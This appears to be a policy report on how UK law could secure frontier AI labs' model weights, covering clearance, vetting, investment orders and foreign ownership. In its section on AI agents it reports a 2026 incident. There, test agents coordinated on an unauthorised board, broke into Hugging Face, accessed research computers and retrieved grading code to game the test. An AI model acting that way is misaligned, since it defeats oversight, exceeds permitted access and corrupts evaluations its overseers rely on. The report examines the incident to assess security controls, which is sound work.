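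- The UK government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025) requires a quantum computing company to keep its scientists, engineers and technology in the UK, and to house its machines there so that the government can have them independently tested.

The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) also lists security audits and a government observer on the board among the conditions ministers have used. None of the notices described here requires vetting for a whole workforce or sets a minimum number of British directors, but the notices are only summaries, and the full orders may go further.

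Suppose an American fund raises its stake in the London lab from 20% to 30%. Ministers can examine the deal because the stake has passed 25%. If they decide that the fund might use its influence to obtain the weights and pass them to another company it owns, they could order the lab to appoint vetted directors, keep the weights on a network that the fund's staff cannot reach, vet everyone who can copy them, and admit an inspector twice a year. The lab would then have much of what FSC provides, without a classified contract.

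But an order must be necessary and proportionate, and must address a risk that comes from the deal. If ministers mainly worry that Chinese hackers could break into the lab, that risk already existed when the fund owned 20%. They might argue that the new money will pay for a more powerful model and so make the lab a bigger target, but that seems a weak basis for a security regime covering 3,000 people.

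A decision to clear a lab that holds no government secrets might survive a legal challenge, because the courts are reluctant to second-guess ministers on national security. LetterOne, an investment group with Russian ultimate owners, brought the first court challenge to a final order under the National Security and Investment Act, over its purchase of the broadband company Upp. Covington's *Five takeaways from the first court challenge* (2025) explains that judges review how ministers reached such a decision, not whether it was right, and that the judgment leaves the government wide discretion.

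The Act also lets ministers examine each deal only once, normally within six months of learning about it and no more than five years after it happened. It does not cover deals made before 12 November 2020, so ministers cannot use Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind to set conditions on Britain's best-known lab. They would have to wait for another deal, which Google might never make. A start-up that raises money every year would give them many more chances.

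Ministers have so far made few final orders. In the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications, looked closely at 60 deals and made nine final orders, one of which blocked a deal, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). Final orders can also apply to British buyers. The UK government's *Acquisition of Amiosec Limited by Pen10 Ltd* (2025) concerns a deal between two British companies, in which ministers made Amiosec keep to the security commitments in its existing contracts.

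Final orders are also more open than FSC. The UK government must publish a notice of each one, as its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains, while a company with FSC may not advertise its clearance. The public can therefore learn that some of Agile Analog's directors need vetting, but not whether a particular defence supplier has a cleared site.

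### Laws against spying and theft

The National Security Act 2023 would cover most thefts of weights by a foreign state. Under section 2, a person who takes, copies or discloses a trade secret without permission can go to prison for up to 14 years if they act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. Closed weights fit the definition of a trade secret well because experts in the field do not generally have them, they would lose value if everyone did, and people would expect their owner to protect them. Weights that anyone can download would not count.

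Section 1 carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, but it might be harder to apply. It covers "protected information", which is information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the safety or interests of the UK. The information does not have to be classified or belong to the government. But a lab restricts access to its weights mainly to protect its business, so prosecutors would have to show that access could also reasonably be expected to be restricted to protect the UK. They would also have to prove that the accused knew, or should have known, that the purpose of their conduct was harmful to the UK.

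The Act's sabotage offence could cover someone who tampered with a model's training on behalf of a hostile state. Ministers can also declare a building a "prohibited place" by regulation if they reasonably consider this necessary for the country's safety or interests. They must consider what the building is for and what information and technology it contains, so a data centre that holds a leading model's weights could qualify. Entering without permission would then be a crime, with heavier penalties for spies, and the police could order people to leave.

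These powers apply to the intruder, so if a foreign agent copied the London lab's weights from a badly protected server, the agent would commit a crime but the lab would not. Declaring the building a prohibited place would not oblige the lab to fit better locks, vet its staff or isolate its network. The threat of prosecution could deter people who live in Britain, but probably not a hacker working from a military base abroad.

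The Official Secrets Act 1989 imposes a duty of care, but only for official material. Under section 8, a government contractor commits an offence by failing to take reasonable care of a document held through its government work, if disclosing that document would be an offence under the Act. An engineer who left a disk of SECRET warship records on a train could face prosecution under section 8. If the disk held only the lab's commercial model weights, section 8 would not apply, because the engineer did not receive them through government work.

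### Secret patents

The Patents Act 1977 gives the government some control over private inventions. When an inventor applies for a patent, the Intellectual Property Office checks the application for kinds of information that ministers have listed as sensitive. If it finds any, the office can forbid the inventor to publish the invention or describe it to others. It keeps the application secret and does not grant the patent while the ban lasts. Ministers must review the ban within nine months of the application and at least once a year after that. Anyone who breaks the ban can be jailed for up to two years.

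UK residents also need permission to apply for a patent abroad if the invention involves military technology or could harm national security, unless they first apply in Britain and six weeks pass without a ban from the patent office.

This power could cover a new chip or a training method with a clear military use, even if the London lab had paid for all the research. But companies do not normally patent weights, and the Act excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". A lab can also avoid the power by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. The ban would restrict what the lab told other people but would not let officials inspect the building where the lab kept the method.

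### What only new legislation could add

The table sets out what each route could do to a lab like the one in London.

| Route | What triggers it | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | The lab agrees to supply a department | Security measures that are proportionate to the contract, including at sites abroad | Anything from a lab that declines the work |
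| Classification | The lab handles or produces government information under a contract | Protection of that information, including weights trained on it | Protection of the lab's original weights |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Someone gains control of the lab or its assets | Vetted directors, secure networks, supervision and other steps to reduce the deal's risks | Measures against risks unrelated to the deal |
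| National Security Act 2023 | Someone spies, steals or commits sabotage for a foreign power, or enters a prohibited place | Punishment of the offender | Better security by the lab |
| Official Secrets Act 1989 | A contractor holds protected official material | Reasonable care of that material | Care of the lab's own models |
| Patents Act 1977 | The lab applies for a patent on a sensitive invention | Silence about the invention | Site security or vetting |

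Ministers could extend some of these routes without a new Act. They could let companies volunteer for FSC, extend the list of deals that need approval to cover more AI companies, or declare important data centres prohibited places. A lab that wanted government help with vetting might welcome the chance to volunteer for FSC.

Ministers would need new legislation to give every lab with a dangerous model a permanent duty to protect it, to require vetting where there is no contract or deal, and to give inspectors a right of entry. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 might fill part of the gap in a crisis, but they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make them again, and a secure data centre takes longer than that to build.

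If the London lab discovered that someone had copied its weights, none of the laws in the table would oblige it to tell the government, unless a contract or a final order already did. The police could investigate the theft if they heard about it, but ministers could not then order the lab to improve its security.

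## Foreign ownership and foreign staff

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in London and belong to American groups. The MOD accepts foreign-owned companies for Facility Security Clearance (FSC), but DeepMind's and OpenAI's British companies would have to appoint a few British directors to meet its board rule. The harder problems are that the American parents control the models, that many researchers are foreign or new to Britain, and that the US government can cut off foreign users, as it did in June 2026.

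### The boards of the British companies

At least half of a cleared company's directors must be British nationals living in the UK. DeepMind, which started in London, has had no British director since June 2016. Its founders left the board on 24 January 2014, at the time of Google's takeover. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists two serving directors, an Irish national living in Ireland and an American living in the United States. The company directly above DeepMind in the group also has one Irish and one American director, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED (12181850)*.

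DeepMind could meet the rule by replacing one of its two directors with a British resident, provided that person chaired the board and had a casting vote. If the MOD wanted a British majority, DeepMind could keep both directors and add three British ones. It could also set up a UK management board, because the rule can apply to that instead. This might suit DeepMind better, since the registered directors do not seem to run the lab. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, kept leading it after he left the board in 2014. So the chief executive's exit, which *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August, took nobody off the registered board.

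Other Alphabet companies employ all of DeepMind Technologies Limited's staff, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*. The Ministry of Defence requires a cleared supplier to employ its security controllers directly, so DeepMind would have to employ at least one person itself, or Alphabet would have to seek clearance through another of its British companies.

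OpenAI's British company also has two directors. Companies House's *Company Overview for OPENAI UK LTD (14367667)* names an American who lives in the United States and OpenAI, L.L.C., a company registered in Delaware. OpenAI's *UK Tax Strategy* (2025) describes the British company as an affiliate of OpenAI, L.L.C. The American company can't count as a British national or go through vetting. If OpenAI, L.L.C. kept its seat, OpenAI UK would need two British directors to make half its board British. ISAC, the MOD team that clears suppliers, might well ask OpenAI, L.L.C. to leave the board anyway, because a company on a supplier's board could expect to see the board's papers.

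The same rule would apply to Anthropic Limited, which has existed since January 2023, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)*. Its American parent's board would not need any British members, but ISAC would have to consider who controls the parent. Unusually, the parent's stockholders share the election of its directors with a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

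These British companies are growing fast. Anthropic's grew from six staff to 43 during 2024, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. OpenAI's averaged 110 staff in 2025, and in April 2026 it leased a London office with room for 544 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

### Whether American owners would fail the FOCI test

The test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) depends on who has the power to direct a company, and Alphabet clearly has that power over DeepMind, which it wholly owns. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows that all of its £1.3 billion turnover came from research and development for other Alphabet companies, and that Google has promised in writing to support it financially. British directors could vote for an expensive security measure, but they would depend on Alphabet to pay for it.

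The question is whether Alphabet might use its power against British interests. An American technology company should do better than a company owned by a hostile state on most of the factors ISAC must review. No foreign government owns Alphabet, and the United States is Britain's closest intelligence partner. The MOD has already given Google Cloud a £400 million contract for sharing classified information, so it evidently does not see American ownership as a bar to sensitive work.

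One sentence in the Ministry of Defence's policy is stricter, requiring ISAC to assess the British company's directors "to ensure that FOCI cannot be exerted" by foreign board members or a foreign owner. Taken literally, this would exclude every wholly foreign-owned subsidiary, since an owner can normally replace the directors. In practice, ISAC presumably accepts arrangements that keep the owner away from classified work, because foreign-owned companies supply a good deal of Britain's defence equipment.

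### How foreign-owned defence suppliers manage

Thales UK, which makes sonar for the Royal Navy, belongs to a French group, and Leonardo UK, which makes radar for fighter aircraft, belongs to an Italian one. The French and Italian states are large shareholders in the respective parent companies, a more direct stake than any foreign government has in Alphabet. Neither company may advertise that it holds FSC, but they probably could not do this work without it.

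According to RUSI, Thales UK is helping to design a model whose backers call it Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". So a French-owned company can apparently count as part of a sovereign British project if enough of the work, and control over it, stays in Britain.

The public can see such terms more clearly when ministers make a final order on a foreign takeover, as they did when the American group ESCO bought Ultra PMES. The owner can still take the profits and set the commercial strategy, but a national security committee, and a director and a security chief appointed on the government's terms, oversee the sensitive work. A lab could copy these arrangements. DeepMind, for instance, could put a defence contract under a committee of vetted British directors and report only the contract's costs and revenue to Alphabet.

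The normal FSC rules then apply to the parent's own staff. The Ministry of Defence requires the site's security controller to make sure, before visitors see anything classified, that they need to know it, hold the right clearance, and have approval from the relevant authority. A chief executive visiting from California would need all three to enter the secure room, regardless of how many of the company's shares she controlled.

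### The parent keeps the model

These arrangements work well for a factory because the British subsidiary of a defence group often has its own engineers, drawings and production line, and could keep making the equipment for some time if its foreign parent broke off contact. The British part of an AI lab, by contrast, depends on its parent for the main product.

The accounts of OpenAI's British company and DeepMind suggest that other companies in their groups own the results of their research. Ingham reports that OpenAI's British company charges its research and development to its parent, and DeepMind does contract research for the rest of Alphabet. The company that pays for such work normally owns the results. DeepMind's computer equipment cost only £709,000, and the accounts now value it at nothing. That is too little equipment to train a frontier model, so the researchers must use computers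 that belong to other parts of the group. Alphabet could keep some of those computers in Britain, but DeepMind Technologies would not own them.

A British subsidiary that trains a copy of its parent's model on SECRET records can withhold the records and the trained copy from the parent, but it still depends on the parent in several ways.

The copy would contain any flaw in the parent's original model. The parent also decides when to release the next version and whether Britain gets it. If the subsidiary skipped two versions, the MOD would have a secure but outdated model.

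Fixing the model's mistakes is also awkward. If the model misreads a SECRET report about a submarine's pumps, the British engineers cannot send the report to their colleagues in California who know how the model was trained. They would have to write an unclassified report that causes the same mistake and send that instead. This would work for simple faults, but some might appear only with the real records.

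The subsidiary could reduce its dependence by keeping the training code as well as the weights, and by employing enough researchers in Britain to change the model without the parent's help. But handing over more would make the London office a more valuable target for thieves, and the parent may refuse to hand over methods it shares with few of its own staff. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said in an answer reported by Allison that because a few foreign countries develop most advanced AI, the government has to balance getting the technology it wants with "the assurance and freedom of action we need".

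### Residence and nationality

Vetting depends heavily on records, and UK Security Vetting (UKSV) can check British records most easily. Departments therefore normally expect an applicant to have lived in the UK for the last three years for a Counter Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check (SC) and ten for Developed Vetting (DV). A department may accept a shorter period, for example from someone who was abroad with the armed forces.

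A foreign national can meet a residence expectation that a British citizen does not, yet still be barred by nationality from some documents. A British researcher who spent six years at Stanford and returned to London last spring falls short of the residence expectation for SC. A French colleague who came to London as a student 11 years ago meets it even for DV. But of the two, only the British researcher could open a document marked UK EYES ONLY, provided she passed vetting.

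Foreign nationals can hold SC, though departments restrict some roles, especially at DV, to British citizens. The Civil Service also reserves certain posts for British nationals, mainly in intelligence, defence and diplomacy. Those rules cover government staff, so they would not stop a foreign engineer from working at a lab. They could affect her if she wanted to move to GCHQ.

A cleared company must give certain security posts to British nationals. British dual nationals can fill these posts "subject to any restrictions", but the policy does not list the restrictions. They probably depend on the other country and on the work, so a British-Canadian might face none on a project where a British-Russian faced several. The company must also report foreign and dual nationals who gain influence over classified staffing, so a lab with managers from many countries might have to make such reports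 often.

A lab can avoid some of these limits by hiring people who already live in Britain. In 2025 Anthropic hired the three founders of HumanLoop, a London AI company, and most of its engineers and researchers, according to City AM. Constantin (2026) warns in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that the American labs' growth is squeezing British start-ups. If clearance rules made long-term UK residents more valuable to the big labs, start-ups would find it even harder to keep these workers.

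### An example: a lab with 1,000 staff

There seems to be no public count of AI researchers in Britain by nationality, so the figures below are assumptions. They illustrate how the residence expectations would work in a London lab with 1,000 staff, half of them foreign nationals.

| Group | Staff | In the UK for the last 5 years | In the UK for the last 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| British only | 400 | 360 (90%) | 300 (75%) |
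| British and another nationality | 100 | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| Foreign only | 500 | 200 (40%) | 50 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 400 |

On these assumptions, 640 people meet the normal expectation for SC and 400 meet it for DV. They could apply without asking for an exception, though some would fail for other reasons. If the work involved UK EYES ONLY material, the foreign nationals would be ineligible, leaving 440 people for SC work and 350 for DV work.

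That is enough for one classified contract, which might need a dozen engineers, but vetting everyone who can copy the lab's weights would be harder. If 100 people can copy them, and they resemble the rest of the staff, 40 would meet the residence expectation for DV. The lab would have to ask for exceptions for the other 60, move them to different work, or wait, possibly until 2036 for someone who arrived in Britain this year.

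The result depends on the mix of staff. If 70% were foreign nationals instead of 50%, with the other proportions unchanged, the number who met the DV expectation would fall from 400 to 280. The proportion would be lower still at a lab that grew quickly by moving people from California, because none of them would have lived in Britain recently. OpenAI had about 200 people in London when it leased an office with room for 544, so the number of its staff Britain can vet could depend on how it fills the remaining desks.

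### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The MOD's rules address the risk that a foreign owner will misuse its power over a British company, but in June 2026 the pressure came from the owner's government.

On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the latter launched three days earlier. According to RUSI, he ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". The US government cited national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about a suspected flaw that might let people bypass the model's safeguards.

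Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users in allied countries had no warning. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) says that legal commentators believed this was the first use of export controls to restrict a live AI service. Earlier controls covered more tangible products, such as computer chips.

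Automated work that some companies had set up to use the newest model stopped immediately, according to SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. On 23 June, Legion, a legal AI start-up, began a court case because its developers in Canada had lost access.

The controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey, but SC Magazine UK reports that Fable 5 came back with checks on users' nationality and that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations. In June, the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT 5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners.

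### What the withdrawal means for a cleared supplier

FSC would not have protected a British customer from the order. Even with a British chair, vetted security staff and an excellent record with ISAC at a lab's London office, its British engineers would still have lost access to their own company's models, because the US regarded them as foreign nationals.

The two countries' rules could together leave very few people able to do the work. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a London lab with 1,000 staff, 150 of the foreign nationals are American and 40 of the dual nationals are British-American. An order like the one in June would let only those 190 people use the model. Under the British rules, 440 people meet the residence expectation for SC and have the nationality required to read UK EYES ONLY records. If 80% of the British-Americans have lived in Britain for five years, and each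 country treats them as its own citizens, only 32 people could use the model on those records.

Keeping a copy of the model in Britain would help. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, recommend this as protection against a "foreign kill switch" and think it is more realistic than trying to build a British rival to the American models.

The legal position is less certain. The June order covered access by any foreign national anywhere, which on its face includes a Royal Navy engineer using a copy in Portsmouth. The lab might have to ask the MOD to stop using the copy or return it. The MOD could refuse, and the US government could not easily make it comply. But the lab would be subject to both a US order and a conflicting contract with the UK government, and would probably stop sending updates or engineers until the two governments settled the matter.

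For this reason Woodward and Rogoyski want Britain to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This seems right, since a contract with Anthropic cannot bind the US Commerce Department. They also want departments to record the risk of losing access in national risk registers and procurement terms. A department could, for example, ask bidders to show how they would keep the service running for six months without help from their parent companies.

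Using a second supplier is weaker protection than it looks. The same government imposed the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month, so a department that switched from one to the other might not have gained much. It could fall back on an open model it had already downloaded, but many of the best ones are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States has reportedly considered restricting Americans' use of them. If it asked its allies to do the same, Britain's main supply and its fallback would both depend on decisions in Washington.

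ISAC could take some of this into account under the FOCI test, which covers indirect power over a company's operations and applies to the foreign owner's government as well as the owner. After June 2026 it would be hard to argue that the US government has no such power over an American lab. But the listed factors are mostly about spying, technology transfer and ownership, and none addresses whether the supplier could keep working if its home government told it to stop. ISAC might reasonably decide that an American lab can be trusted with British secrets, and leave the MOD to judge separately whether the risk of depending on that lab's model is acceptable.

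## Whether clearance stops theft and whether the vetting service could cope

There seems to be no public evidence on how many thefts clearance prevents. The National Audit Office investigated UK Security Vetting (UKSV) in *Investigation into national security vetting* (2018) and *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). It looked at speed, staffing and IT, but did not try to find out whether vetting works. In 2023 it noted that departments complained about slow decisions but not generally about bad ones. However, a department would discover that UKSV had cleared the wrong person only if that person later did harm and someone noticed.

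Failures are also easier to see than successes. A cleared engineer who leaks secrets may end up in court, but if the prospect of vetting puts off a spy, nobody records it. There is no comparison group either, because the government does not give unvetted people regular access to secrets. Suppose 5 of 100,000 cleared people leak something over a decade. We couldn't tell from those five cases whether the number without vetting would have been 6 or 60.

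Refusal figures would at least show how many people vetting turns away. But in April 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, declined to tell Parliament how many people were approved and refused for Developed Vetting (DV) in 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). He said the figures would give insights into the thresholds of the government's safeguards. The remaining evidence is individual cases, which can show how a control failed but not how often controls fail.

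### Leaks from cleared work

Simon Finch, a software engineer, worked for the defence companies BAE Systems and QinetiQ. He wrote out details of a British missile system from memory in a library in Swansea. In October 2018 he emailed them to eight recipients from a hotel in Frankfurt. The Independent reports that he boasted of a "near-photographic" memory and at first claimed to have shared the details with hostile states. According to a news report archived by CIMPLE, the prosecutor told jurors that the document included material classified SECRET and TOP SECRET.

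Finch pleaded guilty under the Official Secrets Act, and in November 2020 the Old Bailey jailed him for four and a half years. The court heard that he had acted out of grievances against several British authorities (Dunton, 2020, *Former civil servant jailed for leaking highly sensitive military information*). The Solicitor General then referred the sentence to the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Fulford, who now leads the vetting review, gave the judgment in *Finch, R. v (Solicitor General's Reference)*.

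Finch worked regularly with such material, so he had presumably passed at least a Security Check (SC). An isolated network or a search at the door would not have stopped him, because he wrote the details from memory. His employers might have stopped him if they had noticed his grievances and reported them, but that depends on managers, and a clearance ends when the holder leaves the job. In an AI lab, a leak from memory would threaten training methods more than weights.

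Chenguang Gong, an American engineer, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, according to the US Department of Justice. They covered technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and for helping fighter aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong admitted stealing trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. That charge does not require the files to be classified, so the company may have kept them on ordinary computers. If so, the case shows that sensitive defence technology can be stolen when it is kept outside the strictest controls.

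Breaches at British defence suppliers are harder to assess. A supplier must report any loss of classified material to the MOD, but the MOD need not tell the public. The American record, including the theft of data on military aircraft, suggests that clearance does not reliably keep out a determined state.

### Thefts from AI companies

The best-documented theft from an AI company took place at Google. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, an engineer, Linwei Ding, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account. They described the chips, networking equipment and software Google uses to train and run large AI models, but did not include model weights. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the documents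 to his own computer. These facts come from the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Ding hid what he was doing. Investigators said he copied material into Apple's Notes program, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, according to eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case*. Prosecutors said he also asked a colleague to swipe into a Google building for him, to make it look as if he was there.

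In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge later overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In September he received a sentence of 12 months minus one day for the thefts, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026). British prosecutors could face the same difficulty, since the trade secrets offence in the National Security Act 2023 also requires a link to a foreign power.

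The control on copying failed most clearly. If Google had handled the documents as SECRET, they would have been on an isolated network, and Ding could not have uploaded them to a personal account. Vetting would probably have done less. A check before Google hired him would have come too early to find his Chinese companies. Later supervision had a better chance of catching him, particularly if the colleague with the badge had reported the request.

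The other case is still an allegation. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former researcher, claiming he copied trade secrets onto his own devices on 25 July, the day he sold the second of two batches of company shares. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* notes that OpenAI is not a defendant.

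If the allegation is true, xAI's monitoring detected the copying 17 days after it happened. Someone with SC would have had to report a large gain from selling shares, but a report made that week would probably not have reached anyone in time to prevent the copying. Vetting also screens mainly for people who might betray the country, so an employee who takes secrets to a rival in the same city might pass every check.

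Two cases are a small sample, and a biased one, because both involve people the companies had already hired. Vetting should help most at the hiring stage, against people like the applicants with false identities whom Anthropic described to investors.

### Which routes to the weights clearance would close

The table covers a hypothetical case in which ministers have found a way to apply SECRET rules to a lab's unreleased weights, with Facility Security Clearance (FSC) for the site and SC for the people who can access the weights.

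| Route | What clearance would add | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| A spy applies for a job | Identity checks, criminal records, MI5 records | Recruits with clean records |
| An employee copies files | An isolated network and a ban on phones | Leaks from memory |
| An intruder enters the building | A site review, controlled rooms and regular inspections | Data centres abroad or outside the clearance |
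| Hackers break in remotely | An isolated network | Computers that serve customers, once the model is on sale |
| A supplier is careless or dishonest | Checks on subcontractors and their staff | Flaws in the chips and software the lab buys |
| A rival copies the model's answers | Nothing | The public product |
| An AI agent misuses its access | An isolated network and vetted operators | Everything the agent can reach inside that network |

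FSC is strongest against physical entry, which its site reviews are well suited to address. Defence companies do face this threat. In November 2026, MI5 and the MOD warned British companies that supply Ukraine about Russian sabotage attempts across Europe (Chapman, 2026, *MI5 and the MOD warn Ukraine suppliers of Russian attacks*). Burning down a data centre does not give a saboteur the model weights, but the fences and guards that hinder saboteurs would also hinder thieves.

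Hackers are probably the greater danger to weights, because they can work from abroad and try repeatedly. Nearly all the protection against them comes from isolating the network, which a lab could do without clearance. Government systems are not a reassuring model either. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reported in December that AI testing had found more than 1,300 security flaws in 18 British government departments. Most departmental systems presumably hold OFFICIAL material, so this is weak evidence about SECRET networks. But attackers can use similar tools, and an FSC inspection every two years would be a slow way to find flaws that AI can find continuously.

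Clearance also would not prevent distillation, which copies a model through its public answers. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused mostly China-based groups of doing this through proxy accounts, according to an Axios report quoted by Currier (2026) in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

### AI agents inside the lab

AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. A lab that uses them for research has to give them accounts and access to computers, much as it would a new employee. But the vetting system has no way to assess an agent, which has no criminal record, bank statements or referees and is not deterred by the threat of prison.

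In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents. The agents got around the limits of the test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the independent evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

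Another part of the incident is more relevant to the theft of weights. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. Nothing in that account suggests that they took weights, but they reached computers they were not supposed to control, as a thief would also have to do.

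SECRET rules would have helped with the first part of the incident, because agents on a network with no physical connection to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face. The rules would have helped less with the second part, because the agents and the research computers might have been inside the same isolated network. To stop an agent there, a lab needs barriers within the network, such as the controls designed for AI computing that RAND and others have proposed.

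If one AI agent will break a rule, hundreds of others may do the same, because copies of one model tend to share its faults. By contrast, it is very unlikely that even two of a lab's 700 vetted engineers would join the same plot. Vetting the engineers who run the agents would make trustworthy people responsible for them, but one person cannot read everything that hundreds of agents do.

Clearance would not necessarily have made OpenAI tell the British government about the incident. The MOD's reporting rules cover incidents that affect government material, and this one may not have involved any. In September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

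### How the vetting service has performed

UKSV has twice fallen badly behind since it opened in January 2017. It was created by merging two older services, shortly after an IT upgrade that went wrong. In the new system's first four weeks, 93% of automated checks against the Police National Computer failed, and officials had to repeat them by hand.

UKSV aims to finish 85% of routine Counter Terrorist Checks (CTC) and SC cases within 25 days, and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. The table shows the proportion finished within those times. The figures up to 2022 come from the two National Audit Office investigations, and those for 2024 come from a minister's answer published on Parallel Parliament.

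| Date | CTC and SC on time | DV on time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | About 90% | About 20% |
| Worst month of 2022 | 15% (September) | 7% (April) |
| November 2022 | 36% | 54% |
| 29 February 2024 | 96% | 93% (new cases only) |

The second collapse followed the pandemic. In 2021–22, requests for DV rose by 57% and requests for CTC and SC by 60%. UKSV had about a third fewer staff than it needed, and its old IT system kept breaking down. Between April and November 2022, 30% of new DV cases took more than 180 days, and more and more applicants dropped out because they had found other jobs.

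UKSV postponed most DV renewals for a year to catch up. The government had already postponed renewals in 2018, 2019 and 2020. UKSV had also missed its target for scheduled aftercare, the checks on DV holders between full reviews, in every month since April 2018. These delays and missed targets were also a security problem, because a later review might find things that a check at the time of hiring can miss, such as Finch's grievances or Ding's Chinese companies.

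In 2023 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Cabinet Office had failed to get vetting under control, and objected to the repeated postponement of renewals, according to techUK's *Committee of Public Accounts publish report*. Civil Service World's *MPs doubt Cabinet Office’s ability to fix security-vetting failings* reported that the MPs had "little faith" that the latest reform plans would do better than earlier ones.

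UKSV recovered, mainly by adding staff. In *Vetting better* (2024), its chief executive, Trish Dreghorn, describes a large increase in staff, help from a rapid response unit at the tax authority, and a central team to book interviews and collect documents. New DV cases were back on target by June 2023, and CTC and SC queues had stabilised by November. Renewals took longest, and only 14% were on time in February 2024. In November 2025 Jarvis told MPs, in an answer headed *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, that UKSV was meeting all its targets.

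Those targets leave room for long waits. If UKSV receives 17,900 DV cases a year, it can finish nearly 2,700 of them late and still meet its 85% target. It also doesn't count the time a case spends with an outside organisation it cannot control, so applicants may wait longer than the official time. Jarvis was asked in April 2026 for the longest recent waits but refused to give them on security grounds, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026).

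That refusal looks overcautious, because close allies publish more. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), reports that its clearance for SECRET material took 70 days over the latest 12 months, exactly its target. In the United States, ClearanceJobs reports that company employees waited 156 days for a Secret clearance and 227 for Top Secret early in the 2026 financial year, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. Britain's targets are shorter, but the comparison is rough because the countries measure time differently.

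### The load that AI labs would add

Whether UKSV could cope with the labs depends much more on the level of vetting than on the number of people. In 2018 UKSV estimated that one DV case took 32 times as much effort as a CTC or SC case. The National Audit Office gives yearly averages from 2018–19 of 164,700 CTC and SC cases and 17,900 DV cases. If each CTC or SC case counts as one unit of work, DV cases account for 572,800 of the 737,500 units a year.

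Suppose that frontier labs employ 5,000 people in Britain and that 500 of them have access to model weights. The 5,000 figure is meant to be high, since OpenAI had only about 200 people in London when it leased its new office.

| Who needs clearance | Extra cases at that level | Extra work for UKSV |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people at SC | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| 5,000 people at SC | 3% | 0.7% |
| 500 people at DV | 2.8% | 2.2% |
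| 5,000 people at DV | 28% | 22% |

UKSV could probably absorb any of the first three. It could also manage a mixture, with DV for the 500 and SC for the other 4,500, which would add 2.8% to its work. DV for everyone would be harder to absorb, because it would add about half as many cases as the rise in DV demand that overwhelmed UKSV in 2021–22. If staffing had to grow in proportion, UKSV would need about 190 people on top of the 877 it had in November 2022, and experienced staff would have to train them.

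Most of this extra work would come in the first year. After that, if a fifth of the 5,000 left each year and the labs replaced them, UKSV would receive about 1,000 new DV cases a year, or 5.6% more than its average, plus renewals. Ministers could spread out the first year's work by starting with the people who have the most direct access to the model weights.

The estimate could be too low, because many lab employees have lived abroad and have complicated finances, so they may take more effort to vet than the average applicant. The 32-to-1 ratio is eight years old, and UKSV has since changed how it works. If DV now takes only 20 times as much effort as SC, the extra work from 5,000 DV cases would still be about 19%.

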